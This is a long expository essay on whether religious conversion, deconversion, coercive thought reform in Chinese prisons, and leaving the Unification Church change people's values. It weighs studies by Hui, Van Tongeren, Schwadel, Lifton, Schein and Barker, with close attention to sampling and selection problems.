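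Schnitker, Felke and colleagues (2014), in *Longitudinal study of religious and spiritual transformation in adolescents*, tested teenagers before a religious summer camp and a year later, so they did not have to rely on memory. They also asked the teenagers straight after the camp about any transformation. According to Hui and colleagues, those who reported a transformation later did better on patience, gratitude, sense of responsibility, life satisfaction, self-esteem and vitality. This is the best evidence that an intense experience can matter more than a change of religious affiliation. But the campers were adolescents, whose values are less settled than adults', and Hui and colleagues regard their experience as recommitment to a faith, not conversion.

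Research on people who leave religion also suggests that averages hide considerable differences between individuals. *The Psychologist* describes a study in which some people, but not all, were less anxious after giving up their faith. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* links leaving to greater anxiety, most strongly among those for whom religion had been highly central, and reports no such effect among those for whom it mattered little. The effects of joining may also depend on how central the new religion becomes, in which case a panel study should record this as well as whether the person has a religion.

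Different kinds of devotion may push values in opposite directions. Among 288 Christians in Chan and colleagues' study, those who felt close to God went on to value security more and self-direction less, while the opposite happened among those whose faith centered on charity and social justice. If half of a group of converts changed in one direction and half in the other, the group's average values could stay the same even though nearly everyone had changed.

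### Choosing a religion that already fits

Even where religious people's values clearly differ from other people's, religion may not have caused the difference. Someone who already values tradition may feel at home in a church, while someone who values independence may visit once and never return. Psychologists call this selection, as opposed to socialization, in which the group changes its members.

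Hui and colleagues found little sign of selection, since neither values nor traits at the start predicted who would convert. Having religious friends didn't predict it either, but believing that only one religion is true did. Nonbelievers who held this belief had about 19 times the odds of becoming Christians, though the figure is very imprecise because there were only 46 converts. Someone who thinks all religions are partly true presumably has less reason to commit to one.

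Hui and colleagues infer that self-selection does not explain the differences between believers and nonbelievers, but their sample was too small to support this. A comparison of 46 converts with 92 nonconverts has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. In Chan and colleagues' larger sample, established Christians and nonbelievers differed by about that much on benevolence and by only 0.4 standard deviations on conformity. If future converts had already been halfway to Christian values before they converted, the study would probably have missed it. On conformity, they did start out midway between the two groups, although their difference from nonconverts was not significant.

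Larger studies that measure how religious people are, rather than whether they convert, do find selection. Chan and colleagues report that a 2014 New Zealand study by Sibley and Bulbulia found that people who cared less about openness to change identified more strongly with their religion a year later. Strong identification also predicted a rise in conservation values, so the influence ran both ways. In Chan and colleagues' own data, Christians who valued benevolence highly became more devout and more charitable over the next two years. In a German panel, Entringer, Gebauer and Kroeger found that religiosity and the Big Five traits affected each other, but personality predicted later religiosity more strongly than religiosity predicted later personality.

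Lenhausen, Schwaba and colleagues (2023), in *Transactional effects between personality and religiosity*, point out that findings like these concern differences between people. If agreeable people become more religious than disagreeable ones, it doesn't follow that someone who becomes more agreeable will then become more religious. A third factor, such as a devout upbringing, could have made a person both agreeable and receptive to religion.

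Selection can also occur after conversion, because some converts leave. Hui and colleagues counted as converts only those who called themselves Christians in the final survey, so the 46 converts include nobody who joined a church and left before then. If the values of those who left had not become more like the church's, excluding them would overstate the effect of conversion.

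## Leaving religion: what former believers keep and how many return

Most people who leave a religion grew up in it, so it had far longer to shape them than a new faith has had to shape a recent convert. This makes former believers a good group for studying whether early values can outlast a change of allegiance. Psychologists compare them with people who are still religious and people who never were, and use the term "religious residue" for ways in which former believers still resemble the religious more than lifelong nonbelievers do.

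### The stairstep

*Religious residue* (Van Tongeren, DeWall and colleagues, 2020) begins with a survey of 3,071 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong. The survey covered their religious identity, beliefs and practices, their exposure to religion as children, their attitudes toward God, how helpful they considered themselves, and whether they preferred everyone in a group to do well or to come out ahead themselves. About 21% said they had once been religious and no longer were. Young (2020), in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past*, reports that current believers scored highest on religiosity, helpfulness and concern for the group, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious. The order was the same in all three places.

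People can overstate how helpful they are, so a second study measured behavior. Its 1,626 participants came from the same countries and were divided about equally among the three groups. They could donate part of their payment to Save the Children and offer 5 to 15 minutes for an extra survey. Current believers gave the most money, former believers gave less, and the never religious gave the least. Among those who agreed to the extra survey, current believers offered more minutes than either of the other groups, and Young reports no difference between those two.

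Young also points out that participants had to state their religious identity first, and a reminder of church may make former believers more generous for a few minutes. Van Tongeren replied that participants had answered so many different questions that this was unlikely to matter, but Young was not persuaded.

We also can't tell from the order of the groups how far apart they are. With about 540 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, which is too small for us to infer much about any one former believer.

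The third study used the New Zealand panel in which Stronge and colleagues tracked converts' traits. Religious people there were about twice as likely to volunteer as nonreligious people. Volunteers who lost their religion in a given year were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. Van Tongeren and colleagues count this as residue, but to show that, they would need to compare these leavers with volunteers who kept their faith. If, for example, 85% of volunteers continue from one year to the next whatever happens to their religion, most leavers will continue too. Young suggests that volunteering may matter to people's sense of themselves whether or not they are religious.

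Other studies have found the same stepwise pattern in other areas. In *No Longer Religious, but Still Spending Money Religiously*, DeWall and Van Tongeren report three studies, with 2,214 participants in total, that support the idea that former believers still like religious products more than people who never believed do. They attribute this in their subtitle to religious rituals and community. Shopping habits are weak evidence about values, though, because someone who still buys an Advent calendar may simply enjoy Advent.

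*Religious Identity and Morality* (2021) comes closer to measuring values. It covered five "moral foundations", which are concerns about care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. In samples of 312 and 957 people, and again among 2,071 young Americans, former believers generally scored between current believers and people who had never been religious. In The Conversation's *Faith still shapes morals and values even after people are done with religion*, two of the researchers mention one exception: former and current believers cared about fairness to a similar degree.

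### Values of young Americans who left

The best evidence on Schwartz's values comes from the National Study of Youth and Religion, which surveyed the same Americans four times over ten or eleven years, from adolescence to their mid-to-late twenties. *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans* (Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues, 2021) compares those who had a religion throughout, those who gave one up between surveys, and those who never had one. The consistently religious cared most about tradition, conformity and security, the never affiliated cared least, and the leavers fell in between. The leavers did not differ significantly from the never affiliated on benevolence. The clearest sign of their former religion is therefore in their respect for rules and customs, and there is less sign of it in their care for other people, where Van Tongeren and colleagues had reported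 it.

The two researchers write in The Conversation that former believers' morals and values are more like those of religious Americans than like those of other nonreligious Americans. The weaker claim in the study's abstract is that former believers are closer to the religious on conservation values than the never affiliated are. If the never affiliated averaged 3 on some value and the religious averaged 5, an average of 3.3 among former believers would satisfy the weaker claim. The stronger claim would require an average above 4.

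*‘Residue effect’* (Gayman, 2021) reports that leavers cared more than the never affiliated about self-direction, hedonism and achievement, so on these values they did not fall between the religious and the never affiliated. Schwadel and colleagues speculate that people whose religion had discouraged independence, pleasure and ambition were enjoying a new freedom.

This result is odd because self-direction lies opposite tradition and conformity in Schwartz's circle, yet the leavers scored higher than the never affiliated on both sides. Perhaps some had kept their church's outlook while others had rebelled against it, and the average combined the two groups. Or the leavers may simply have rated more of the listed values highly. In either case, the typical former believer does not just hold a current believer's values more weakly.

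The residue in security, conformity and tradition was strongest among former evangelical Protestants, and smaller and less consistent among former Catholics and mainline Protestants. Schwadel suggests this is because evangelicals take part in their religion more and hear its message more often. But evangelicals may also have started out higher on these values, in which case they would still be higher after leaving even if every group changed by the same amount.

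Some lasting effects of a religious upbringing aren't values. Glass, Sutton and Fitzgerald (2015) used another American panel, the National Longitudinal Study of Adolescent Health (Add Health), to follow teenagers who left conservative Protestant denominations. These teenagers married and had children later than those who stayed, but they still tended to end their education early. Leaving a church at 16 can change what a person wants from family life without changing their school, their parents' income or what their parents think of college.

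### Politics, and belief that never went away

Former believers seem to keep very little of their old politics. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025), by Van Tongeren, Schwadel and two colleagues, drew on eight samples with 11,017 people. Petrova (2025), in *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion*, reports that in five of the six adult samples, former believers were more liberal than current believers and generally close to people who had never believed. When the researchers pooled all six, former believers were the most liberal of the three groups.

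One of the other samples was the same 2,071 young Americans who had shown residue in their moral foundations. Those who had left religion did not differ significantly in their politics from those who had never had one. So people can keep some of their old concern for authority and purity while giving up the political outlook that often goes with it. However, the researchers measured politics with a single question about being liberal or conservative, which could hide residue on particular issues such as abortion.

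Some of what researchers call residue may be belief that the person never gave up. These studies mostly sort people by whether they identify with a religion, and people can stop identifying with one while still believing. Van Tongeren himself says in the John Templeton Foundation's *Here’s How Religion Imprints Us Even When We Walk Away* that people left evangelicalism after the 2016 election without necessarily ceasing to believe in God. Springtide Research Institute's *What happens after young people leave religious institutions?* reports that many young Americans who have left these institutions still pray and believe in a higher power, though they distrust the institutions about as much as young people who never belonged to one.

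Belief without membership could easily make former believers fall, on average, between the religious and the never religious. Schwadel finds that unaffiliated people who believe in God are far more likely than other unaffiliated people to share the policy preferences of the religious (Gayman, 2026, *New research shows God-believing ‘nones’ align closely with religious Americans*). If a larger share of former believers than of the never religious believe in God, former believers will look more religious on average, even if those who lost their faith kept nothing from it. To find residue in the strict sense, researchers would have to look only at people who have rejected the beliefs as well as the label.

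Such people may not welcome what remains of their religion. In *To Hell With the Devil*, Van Tongeren, Brady and colleagues (2024) studied lingering negative beliefs, which earlier work on residue had mostly ignored. Phelps-Roper's fear of God's wrath on the road to South Dakota is one example, and some former white supremacists report similarly unwanted thoughts. A person can fear hell for years after deciding it doesn't exist, but this fear is not a value, because it doesn't express anything the person thinks worth pursuing.

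### Were leavers always in between?

The staircase could also appear without former believers having kept anything from religion. Suppose believers score an average of 7 out of 10 on valuing tradition, people who never believed score 3, and former believers score 5. The former believers may have started at 7 and dropped only halfway to 3. Or they may have been at 5 all along, liked church less than other members did, and left without changing their values. Measuring values only after people have left can't distinguish these two explanations.

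The National Study of Youth and Religion tracked religion from the start, when many of the leavers still had one, but it probably didn't track their values from the start. According to the Kenan Institute for Ethics' *Measuring Morality*, the study's fourth and last wave included items from the institute's own morality survey, which contained a version of Schwartz's questionnaire. If researchers measured values only in that wave, they cannot say what the leavers valued before they left.

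Some evidence suggests that people who leave a religion differ from those who stay even before they leave. Pew Research Center's *Faith in Flux* (2009) asked American adults about their religious lives as children and teenagers. Among people raised Catholic, 86% of those who were still Catholic said they had gone to Mass every week as children, compared with 74% of those who now had no religion. For their teenage years, the figures were 69% and 44%. Among people who had never had a religion, 10% said they had attended services weekly as children and 6% as teenagers. As teenagers, future leavers were therefore already attending less often than those who stayed Catholic, but more often than those who never had a religion.

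These reports rely on memory, but Hayward and colleagues found that people remember childhood churchgoing fairly consistently. A more serious problem is that about a third of these former Catholics gave up religion before adulthood, so some of their low teenage attendance came after they left. The difference in childhood attendance is harder to explain this way, though it probably reflects the parents' habits more than the child's values.

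Parents' habits also matter because people who leave a religion come disproportionately from homes where it was weak. In *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?*, a report on more recent Pew surveys, Alper, Tevington and colleagues (2025) found that 82% of people from the most religious households still identified with their childhood religion, compared with 47% from the least religious. Even if leaving changed nobody's values, leavers would on average have absorbed less of their religion's values than those who stayed.

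Particular convictions can also lead people to leave religion. The Society Pages, a sociology site, reports that in a cohort of young Americans followed from 2003 to 2013, supporters of same-sex marriage left religious institutions much faster than opponents did. The supporters who left held a value that conflicted with their church while they still belonged to it.

Researchers followed the last of the 2025 samples, 1,857 adolescents and young adults, and recorded their religion and political orientation several times. People tended to leave religion first and become more liberal afterwards, and their politics did not significantly predict whether they would leave. This is good evidence that people really change after leaving, but there was no residue to explain in politics. Comparable data are missing for tradition, conformity and security, where the residue is clearest.

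Both explanations are probably partly right.

### Does the residue fade?

*Religious Identity and Morality* suggests that the effect of religion on moral foundations may erode with time. The researchers say in The Conversation that the longer people have been out of religion, the more they resemble those who were never religious. A review from Brigham Young University (2025) lists charitable giving, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority and concern for purity among the things that weaken. Such fading would suggest that leavers had kept something from religion and were gradually losing it, because if they had always been between believers and lifelong nonbelievers, their distance from the nonbelievers should not shrink.

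Everyone in the youth study was about the same age at the end, so participants who had been out of religion longer had also spent fewer years in it. A 26-year-old who has been out for ten years left at 16, while one who has been out for two years left at 24, after eight more years of religion. The early leaver may look less religious because the residue has had longer to fade or because there was less of it to begin with, and the study can't separate these two explanations.

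People who return to religion could also make religious thinking appear to fade among former believers. If the leavers who still think most like believers are the most likely to return, the average for the remaining former believers will move closer over time to that of people who were never religious, even if no individual changes.

### How many return

Published return rates vary partly because they are percentages of different groups. In its 2009 report, Pew found that 44% of American adults had a different religious affiliation from the one they grew up with, counting "none" as an affiliation. The other 56% had the same one, but about one in six of them, or 9% of all adults, said they had once had a different faith.

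Of every 100 adults, 44 had left religion and stayed away, and 9 had left and come back. So 9 of the 53 who had ever left returned, or about 17%. The margin of error on the 9 is 5 points either way, so the share could be anywhere from about 8% (4 out of 48) to 24% (14 out of 58).

Pew defined change broadly. A Baptist who became a Methodist and then a Baptist again counts as having returned, and so does someone raised without religion who joined a church for a while. Most people who talk about returning to their childhood faith don't mean either case.

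In a survey that Pew Research Center published in 2015, 52 of every 100 American adults raised Catholic had left the church at some point. Of those 52, 28 no longer considered themselves Catholic in any way, 13 were "cultural Catholics", who identified with Catholicism in some way but not as their religion, and 11 had returned, which is 21% of those who left.

WWRN's *Vast majority of U.S. Catholics who left the church can’t imagine returning* wrongly gives the 11% as a share of those who had left, which cuts the return rate in half. The Catholic website Aleteia (2015) reports that 17% of current American Catholics have left and come back. This is consistent with Pew's numbers: 59 of every 100 people raised Catholic are Catholic now, including 11 who left and returned. Those 11 are 19% of the 59, and the share falls a little once converts are added to the total. The 21% of leavers who returned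 is the relevant figure for how often leaving is permanent, because the 17% is a share of current Catholics.

The 2025 Pew report can't provide a return rate because it compared only people's childhood and present religion. Someone raised Catholic who spent twenty years as an atheist and then returned to the Church counts as never having switched. By this measure, 35% of adults had moved away from the religion, or lack of one, in which they grew up, and 56% still identified with their childhood religion.

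All these surveys record people's religion partway through their lives, so some leavers will return later and some who have returned will leave again. In the 2009 survey, roughly two thirds of people raised Catholic or Protestant who now had no religion had changed at least twice, though moving from atheist to agnostic counted as a change. People's own expectations suggest that few will return. According to Religion & Politics' *Vast Majority of U.S. Catholics Who Left the Church Can’t Imagine Returning*, 77% of people raised Catholic who no longer identified with the religion could not see themselves going back.

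*Family Formation and Returning to Institutional Religion in Young Adulthood* (Uecker, Mayrl and Stroope, 2016) found a similar pattern by following the same people over time. It used Add Health data on people who had been involved in religion as teenagers and then left. Most did not return to regular attendance in young adulthood, and fewer returned than the researchers had expected.

### Who goes back

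Most people who leave religion do so before they start a family. Alper and colleagues found that 53% of those who went from a religion to none did so before they were 18, and another 36% before they were 30. Sociologists have long suspected that marriage and children then bring some of them back. In *Religious Participation in Early Adulthood*, Stolzenberg, Blair-Loy and Waite (1995) proposed that age and family each affect the rise in churchgoing in early adulthood in ways that depend on the other, and argued against treating them as competing explanations.

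Uecker and colleagues compared people in different family situations with single people who had no children. Married people, with or without children, and single parents were more likely to return to religious services. Unmarried couples living together without children were less likely to. Only married parents were clearly more likely to identify with a religion again, though there was marginal evidence for married people without children.

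It is less clear how people's reasons for leaving affect their chances of returning. Pew's 2009 survey can't show which reasons make return more likely, because Pew asked people who were still away. Returning would seem easier for someone who drifted away than for someone who concluded that the teachings were false. But among former Catholics without a religion, 71% said they had drifted away and 65% said they had stopped believing the teachings, so many had done both. About a third said they just hadn't found the right religion yet, which leaves them open to religion but not necessarily to the one they left.

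The surrounding society matters too. In 2007, 46% of Americans raised without a religion still had none. In the 2023–24 survey, the share was 73%. The effect of a nonreligious upbringing presumably did not grow much stronger in sixteen years, but it became easier to live and marry without joining a church. That change probably also makes it easier for former believers to stay away.

### Old values or family life?

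A new parent may go back to church because the birth of a child revived an old conviction, as it revived Westboro's ideas about parenting in Phelps-Roper. But the parent may also want a Sunday school, other families to talk to, or peace with the grandparents. Someone who returns for those reasons has not necessarily recovered an earlier value.

The results for single parents favor the practical explanation. They were more likely than childless single people to return to services but not more likely to identify with a religion again, as one would expect if they came for their children's sake. This evidence is not conclusive, because some of them may have still identified with their religion after they stopped attending, and so could not be counted as identifying with it again.

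Marriage is harder to interpret. It may lead people back to church, or people who still care about tradition may be more inclined both to marry and to go to church. In the second case, the wedding did not revive an old value, because they had held it throughout. Denton and Uecker (2018), in *What God has Joined Together*, found that marriage and parenthood can strengthen religious commitment among young adults who are already religiously engaged. This is better evidence that family life builds on a commitment people still have than that it restores one they have lost.

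The residue studies support the same conclusion. If many leavers still pray, believe in God or value tradition more than lifelong nonbelievers do, they have little to change when they return. Researchers could test this by measuring how much people value tradition before they leave, while they are away and after they come back. If it falls and then recovers, the old value has resurfaced. If it stays high throughout, the person never lost it. If it falls and stays low while attendance recovers, the person has returned to church without valuing tradition as much as before.

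## Western prisoners of Chinese thought reform and their lives after release

In the early 1950s the Chinese Communists tried to change the values of Western prisoners by controlling almost everything they saw, heard and did for years. Most people who leave a religion do so by choice and at their own pace, but these prisoners had not asked to change. Their cases are about the best available test of how far outside pressure can alter an adult's values.

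"Thought reform" was the Chinese Communists' program for remaking people whose outlook they considered wrong. They ran it in universities, offices, villages and prisons, including those where they held several hundred Westerners. The American journalist Edward Hunter popularized the English name "brainwashing", a translation of the Chinese colloquialism *hsi nao* ("wash brain"). Kushner (2022), in *The Real Manchurian Candidates*, notes that the CIA employed Hunter at times, and that the French reporter Robert Guillain had already written about the "washing" of Chinese brains at the start of 1950. People soon associated the word with an irresistible technique for controlling minds, and some later applied it to new religions.

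The Communists saw thought reform as a cure. In a 1942 speech, Mao compared correcting a man's errors to removing his appendix. Schein's *Brainwashing* attributes their confidence in reform partly to the party's history. Marxists expected the right outlook to come from the urban working class, but Mao had built his movement on peasants, so he had to assume that people of any background could learn it.

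### Inside the cell

The fullest study of the Western prisoners is *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), by the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton. In Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners, 13 of them missionaries, who had just come out of Chinese prisons, and 15 Chinese intellectuals who had left the mainland. All the Westerners described much the same sequence of pressures, which Lifton illustrates with the case of a French doctor he calls Charles Vincent.

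Five men with revolvers arrested Vincent on a street in Shanghai, where he had a lucrative practice. Prisoners like him lost contact with everyone they knew. Schein reports that they could not send or receive mail, could read only Communist newspapers, and could form close friendships only as part of the reform. Vincent shared a small cell with eight Chinese prisoners, all further along in their own reform and hoping to earn release by helping with his. They sat him in the middle and shouted at him to confess. Interrogators questioned him at night, and when he insisted that he was innocent, they chained his ankles and handcuffed his arms behind his back. He had to eat like a dog, and his cellmates opened his trousers when he needed to urinate. He went without sleep for eight days and nights.

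On the second night Vincent invented an American spy ring, but the interrogator rejected the story because its details were inconsistent. Vincent then tried to recall every conversation with friends from the previous twenty years. After about three weeks his captors also made him list everyone he knew in China, and the descriptions he wrote turned into denunciations. Denouncing his friends also cut him off from his old life.

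Next he had to learn to see his past from "the people's standpoint", which treated news and espionage as the same thing. He had once told an acquaintance, an American military attaché, the price of shoes and mentioned that he couldn't buy gasoline. He now confessed that he had given the attaché economic intelligence.

After two months his captors suddenly removed Vincent's chains. The interrogator spoke kindly, let him sit down, and promised to release him soon if he confessed fully and worked at reforming himself. Three weeks later Vincent joined the cell's study group, which met for ten to sixteen hours a day. One prisoner read aloud from a Communist text, and each of the others gave his opinion and criticized everyone else's. They also had to report their own "wrong thoughts", and a prisoner who had none to report was accused of resisting. At first Vincent said what the group wanted to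 hear, but over weeks and months he came to apply its judgments to himself. By the end of his three and a half years in prison, he was working as a doctor and teacher again and had become a sympathetic student of Communism, and his cellmates and the officials treated him as reformed.

The captors often used a prisoner's existing values to make him feel guilty, and did not try to replace them all. One instructor asked a priest whether he believed in serving others, then asked who had made his bed at the mission. The priest had to admit that his servant had. A prisoner could condemn his past conduct in this way without changing his values.

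### What they believed after release

Lifton sorted the 25 Westerners by what they said and felt soon after release. He called 15 "obviously confused", because they knew that thought reform had affected them and were struggling to work out what they believed. Eight were "apparent resisters", who denounced their captors, and two were "apparent converts", who defended them. He added "apparent" because he found more Communist influence in the resisters, and more doubt in the converts, than they admitted.

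Vincent was one of the confused. When he first met Lifton, five days after crossing the border, he asked whether Lifton was on the people's side or the imperialists'. By their last interview, he was calling the Communists cruel.

A Belgian bishop, whom Lifton calls Hans Barker, was one of the resisters. During the long discussions he silently translated the Communists' terms into his own, putting God in place of the state and his parishioners in place of the people, so that he could confess sincerely, as a Catholic, to being selfish.

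In 1958 Lifton revisited many of his 25 subjects and obtained information on 21 of them. Most had become more hostile to Communism than before their arrest. He judged only one of the 25 to be a truly successful convert, and he knew of only one or two more among the scores of other prisoners he had heard about.

Former prisoners often regained their old outlook when they returned to their old surroundings. Father Vechten, a Dutch priest, had led a cell of Westerners through their reform and made many concessions to his captors. On his way home he stopped in Rome and wept in St. Peter's, and he told Lifton that he then began to think and judge more as he had before prison. Prison may only have suppressed his Catholic outlook, or the people who welcomed him in Rome may have taught it to him again.

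Thought reform had some lasting effects. Vechten thought it had made him more conscious of guilt. When a colleague blamed his racket for a bad shot at table tennis, Vechten told him, half joking, that a Chinese prison would teach him which faults were his own. Mr. Kallmann, a German businessman, introduced criticism sessions at home in the name of democracy. One of his children confessed to staying on the toilet to avoid drying the dishes, but the children soon all had too much homework to attend. Lifton concludes that no one who has been through prison thought reform ever completely abandons its picture of the world. His examples are mostly habits of self-criticism and lingering fears, and they don't show that the men still held Communist values.

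### How far to trust Lifton's study

The rate of one lasting convert in 25 is very uncertain. Even if the 25 had been a random sample of Western prisoners, the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 20%. Lifton may also have missed converts. Three passed through Hong Kong while he was there, but two refused to discuss their experiences with him, and he did not meet the third until 1958. Selection bias was worse among his Chinese subjects, many of whom had left the mainland because they disliked thought reform. Anyone it had won over had less reason to leave.

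Lifton was a former US Air Force psychiatrist who had interviewed American prisoners returning from Korea. He reported that thought reform had mostly failed to make converts, a finding that is more credible because a Cold War researcher might have been tempted to exaggerate the enemy's power over minds. His explanations of why people responded differently are less reliable. He already knew how they had reacted to prison when he looked for causes in their childhoods, and he discussed guilt and identity with them during the interviews, so some may have learned to describe themselves in his terms.

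The historian Kushner objects that Lifton drew his evidence from people leaving a country in deep turmoil and treated brainwashing as specifically Chinese and Communist. He points out that imperial Japan had also pressed left-wing intellectuals to recant and then let them rejoin society. He also thinks Western scholars have paid too little attention to what the Chinese were trying to achieve. Chinese officials wanted former enemies to thank them in public because this made the new state look just and merciful. If that was the aim, a prisoner's gratitude could serve it whether or not his values had changed.

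The first criticism is fair, but the second is overstated. Lifton wrote that every country had experienced inquisitions and mass conversion movements, and he compared thought reform with practices in the United States.

Returning prisoners also came under pressure to disown what they had said in China, which makes their later statements hard to interpret. Lifton thought this pressure was especially strong for Americans. Some returnees may have changed their minds, while others only learned what not to say. Their memories could also change. In his first interviews, Bishop Barker admitted wondering whether there was some imperialism in him. By 1958 he was telling stories about outwitting his jailers, and he assured another former prisoner that he had confessed nothing.

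### Father Simon

The one lasting convert was a French Jesuit whom Lifton calls Father Simon. He had taught science in China for twenty years and wanted to stay there. At first he resisted so stubbornly that, according to a cellmate, his captors questioned him for three days without letting him sleep. But he realized he could stay only if he changed his mind, and decided to adopt the Communist view wherever he was in doubt. About a year after his arrest he came to feel guilty. He made a list of ten things he must never mention, and within six months he had told his captors all of them.

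By his last year in prison, Simon was afraid of being released. When he was sentenced, he asked the court to drop the order expelling him from China but did not ask for a shorter term. In Hong Kong he argued with everyone. A fellow Jesuit tried to shock him out of his new views by showing him the lurid accusations that Chinese newspapers had printed about him. Simon was angry at first but then decided that the Communists' justice department told the truth and only their propaganda department exaggerated.

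Three and a half years after his release, he was teaching at a Catholic school in France and still called his imprisonment "one of the best periods of my life". He conceded only that the Communists sometimes lied, though less than the other side. His superiors let him believe what he liked as long as he didn't proclaim it too loudly, and he mostly confided in the volunteers who drove him to preach in outlying areas.

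Even Simon did not give up his religion. He told Lifton that he would have followed the Communist Party without restriction if it had not demanded that he put it above his faith. This agrees with Lake and colleagues' finding that people rarely change the values they rank highest. Simon also thought Communists were humble and that guilt was good for a Christian, so he had partly found in Communism what he already admired as a priest.

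Lifton attributes Simon's conversion to a lifelong tendency to embrace causes completely. Simon had come back from three years in the United States so enthusiastic about American science that he annoyed his French colleagues. On this view, he committed himself to his new beliefs in the same way he had to earlier ones.

### Support for the new beliefs

Schein, an American psychologist, estimated that perhaps 50 Western civilians went through the full thought reform procedure. He found that lasting conversion was rare and required a prisoner somewhat predisposed to it and a skillfully run group cell. Almost all the successful cases came from a single prison in Peking. He argued that a new attitude would last only to the extent that it fitted the person's other values and had support from people back home.

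*Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) draws on interviews with fifteen Americans three to five years after their experience. Schein and his colleagues chose people who had been through the full force of thought reform and had either changed or resisted, so the sample can't show how common either outcome was. Schein describes several returnees who wondered how they could have believed what they said in prison, and several who wavered between the two sides. Several others still believed they had been guilty and tried to live by what they had learned, even where this made them unpopular. The last group's changes rested on ethical principles that Communism shares with other systems, which supports Schein's view that a new belief lasts better when it fits old values.

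The evidence that it also needs social support is mixed. Lifton's other apparent convert, the Canadian teacher he calls Jane Darrow, was the daughter of missionaries and spent more than four years in prison. At the border someone handed her a letter from a friend who had been released earlier and still defended the Communists. She had resolved not to mention the chains, and she praised her captors to the press. Back in Canada, her views changed depending on which friend she was talking to. She saw less of the man who had written the letter than of an older woman, an anti-Communist liberal who listened for hours and gently pointed out inconsistencies. Three months after her release, Darrow predicted that she would go back to being a "left-wing liberal", and by 1958 she more or less had.

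Darrow's case fits Schein's argument, but the older woman's politics were close to what Darrow's own had been before prison. The woman's company may have changed Darrow's mind, or it may only have made it easier for Darrow to return to convictions she had never lost. Simon is a clearer exception to the argument, since he kept his beliefs although nearly everyone around him disagreed with him. Lifton thinks this opposition helped Simon keep them, because he had always enjoyed defying people.

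### American prisoners of war in Korea

The Chinese also tried to indoctrinate captured soldiers during the Korean War. Most were captured in the winter of 1950–51, and more than 40% died within six months. Schein, who interviewed survivors as an Army psychologist, reports that the Chinese separated officers from their men, planted informers and rewarded cooperation with food. Estimates of how many Americans collaborated at least once range from 10% to 70%, depending on what counts as collaboration. But Schein found almost no ideological conversion, and most of those who signed peace petitions or made broadcasts were trying to survive.

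The soldiers lived among other Americans, and when the Chinese introduced group self-criticism, the men turned it into a joke. In Peking, a lone Westerner shared a cell with people who took it seriously. This difference may explain much of the gap in results, though the lectures in the camps were also crude, and one lecturer told the men that very few Americans owned cars.

In *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War*, Qu (2023) found that many American prisoners rallied around the Ku Klux Klan to resist indoctrination. The Americans were meanwhile trying to convert Chinese prisoners to democracy, and the strongest resistance came from men loyal to the code of the Paoge, an old secret society. By 1951 the authorities on both sides had realized that their indoctrination programs were futile and switched to other ways of controlling the camps.

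When the Korean War ended, 21 American prisoners chose to stay with the Chinese, which many people at home took as proof of brainwashing. Kushner points out that more than 25,000 Chinese and North Korean prisoners also refused to go home. Neither number measures how many men had changed their values, because a prisoner could have many reasons for preferring one country to another. Qu reports, for example, that the Americans ran their camps with crude violence. Most of the 21 later left China, though James Veneris stayed for the rest of his life. Family ties in either country may have influenced these decisions.

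## Leaving the Unification Church: deprogramming, exit counseling and unaided departure

During the 1970s many parents in the United States and Britain believed that new religions had brainwashed their adult children. They worried most about the Unification Church, which the Korean evangelist Sun Myung Moon founded in Seoul in 1954 and whose members regarded him as the Messiah. Its Western converts were mostly young, middle-class and well educated. They moved into the church's centers, sold flowers and candles in the street, sometimes for sixteen hours a day, and married partners whom Moon picked for them. In *The Unification Church* (2018), the sociologist Eileen Barker, who spent years studying the converts, cites a late-1970s survey that asked about a thousand Americans for their opinions of 155 people. Only 1% admired Moon, and only the murderer Charles Manson was rated lower.

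Unification Church converts, unlike the prisoners in Peking, could leave, and researchers could count how many did. Yet parents heard that the church's methods were irresistible and their effects permanent, so that only a kidnapping could bring a son or daughter back.

### How many left unaided

The best count of departures comes from Barker, who followed 1,017 people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in London in 1979 (*Stepping out of the ivory tower*, 2011). About 10% of them, or 102 people, joined as full-time members for more than a week. About 51 were still full-time members after one year, and about 41, or 4% of the original group, after two. Some secondary accounts say that 8% joined, but on either figure about half or more of the joiners had left within two years. Marc Galanter got very similar results in a study of 104 workshop guests in the United States at about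 the same time.

The sociologist James Beckford estimated that about 75% of the Unification Church's British recruits left within a year. Barker's figure may be lower because she didn't count people who left in their first week. If another hundred people had joined and left within days, counting them would have raised her figure to 75%.

With this much turnover, a small church can have many former members. When Barker said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Unificationists, indignant listeners called in. One caller, the chair of a British group called FAIR that opposed the church, said he knew of hundreds of people who had joined. Both could have been right, because many of those people could have left since.

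Barker concludes that people could resist the church's techniques and that the effects could be reversed. Defenders of the mind-control theory reply that it never required a 100% success rate. They point out that only about 1% of the audience came forward at Billy Graham's evangelistic rallies, and those people then went home to their families and jobs, whereas 4% of Barker's workshop guests were still working full-time for Moon two years later. The comparison is loose, since people who agree to a residential workshop are already curious. But Barker's figures are consistent with a weaker claim, that the church put unfair pressure on people and sometimes deceived them. The Spectator's review of her book (1984) mentions that 18% of American members didn't realize it was Moon's church until after they joined.

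### What deprogrammers and exit counselors did

Deprogramming began in the early 1970s. Its best-known practitioner was Ted Patrick, a former boxer who had worked for Governor Ronald Reagan in California. According to Time's *The Darker Side of Sun Moon*, Patrick claimed to have rescued 1,000 young people from the Unification Church and other groups. The New York Review of Books describes how Patrick abducted Chris Edwards, a member for seven months, at his parents' request. Two big men climbed into the back of a car outside a Holiday Inn and pinned Edwards's arms while he begged God to save him. The church had taught him to think of Patrick as Satan.

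Published accounts of deprogramming describe similar steps. The deprogrammers took the member away from the group, often to a motel room. They talked about themselves to win his trust, and encouraged him to think about his family and his life before he joined. They argued against the group's teaching and told him things about the group he didn't know. If he chanted or meditated to shut them out, they interrupted him. Then they waited for a sign that he had given up his allegiance, a moment some called "snapping".

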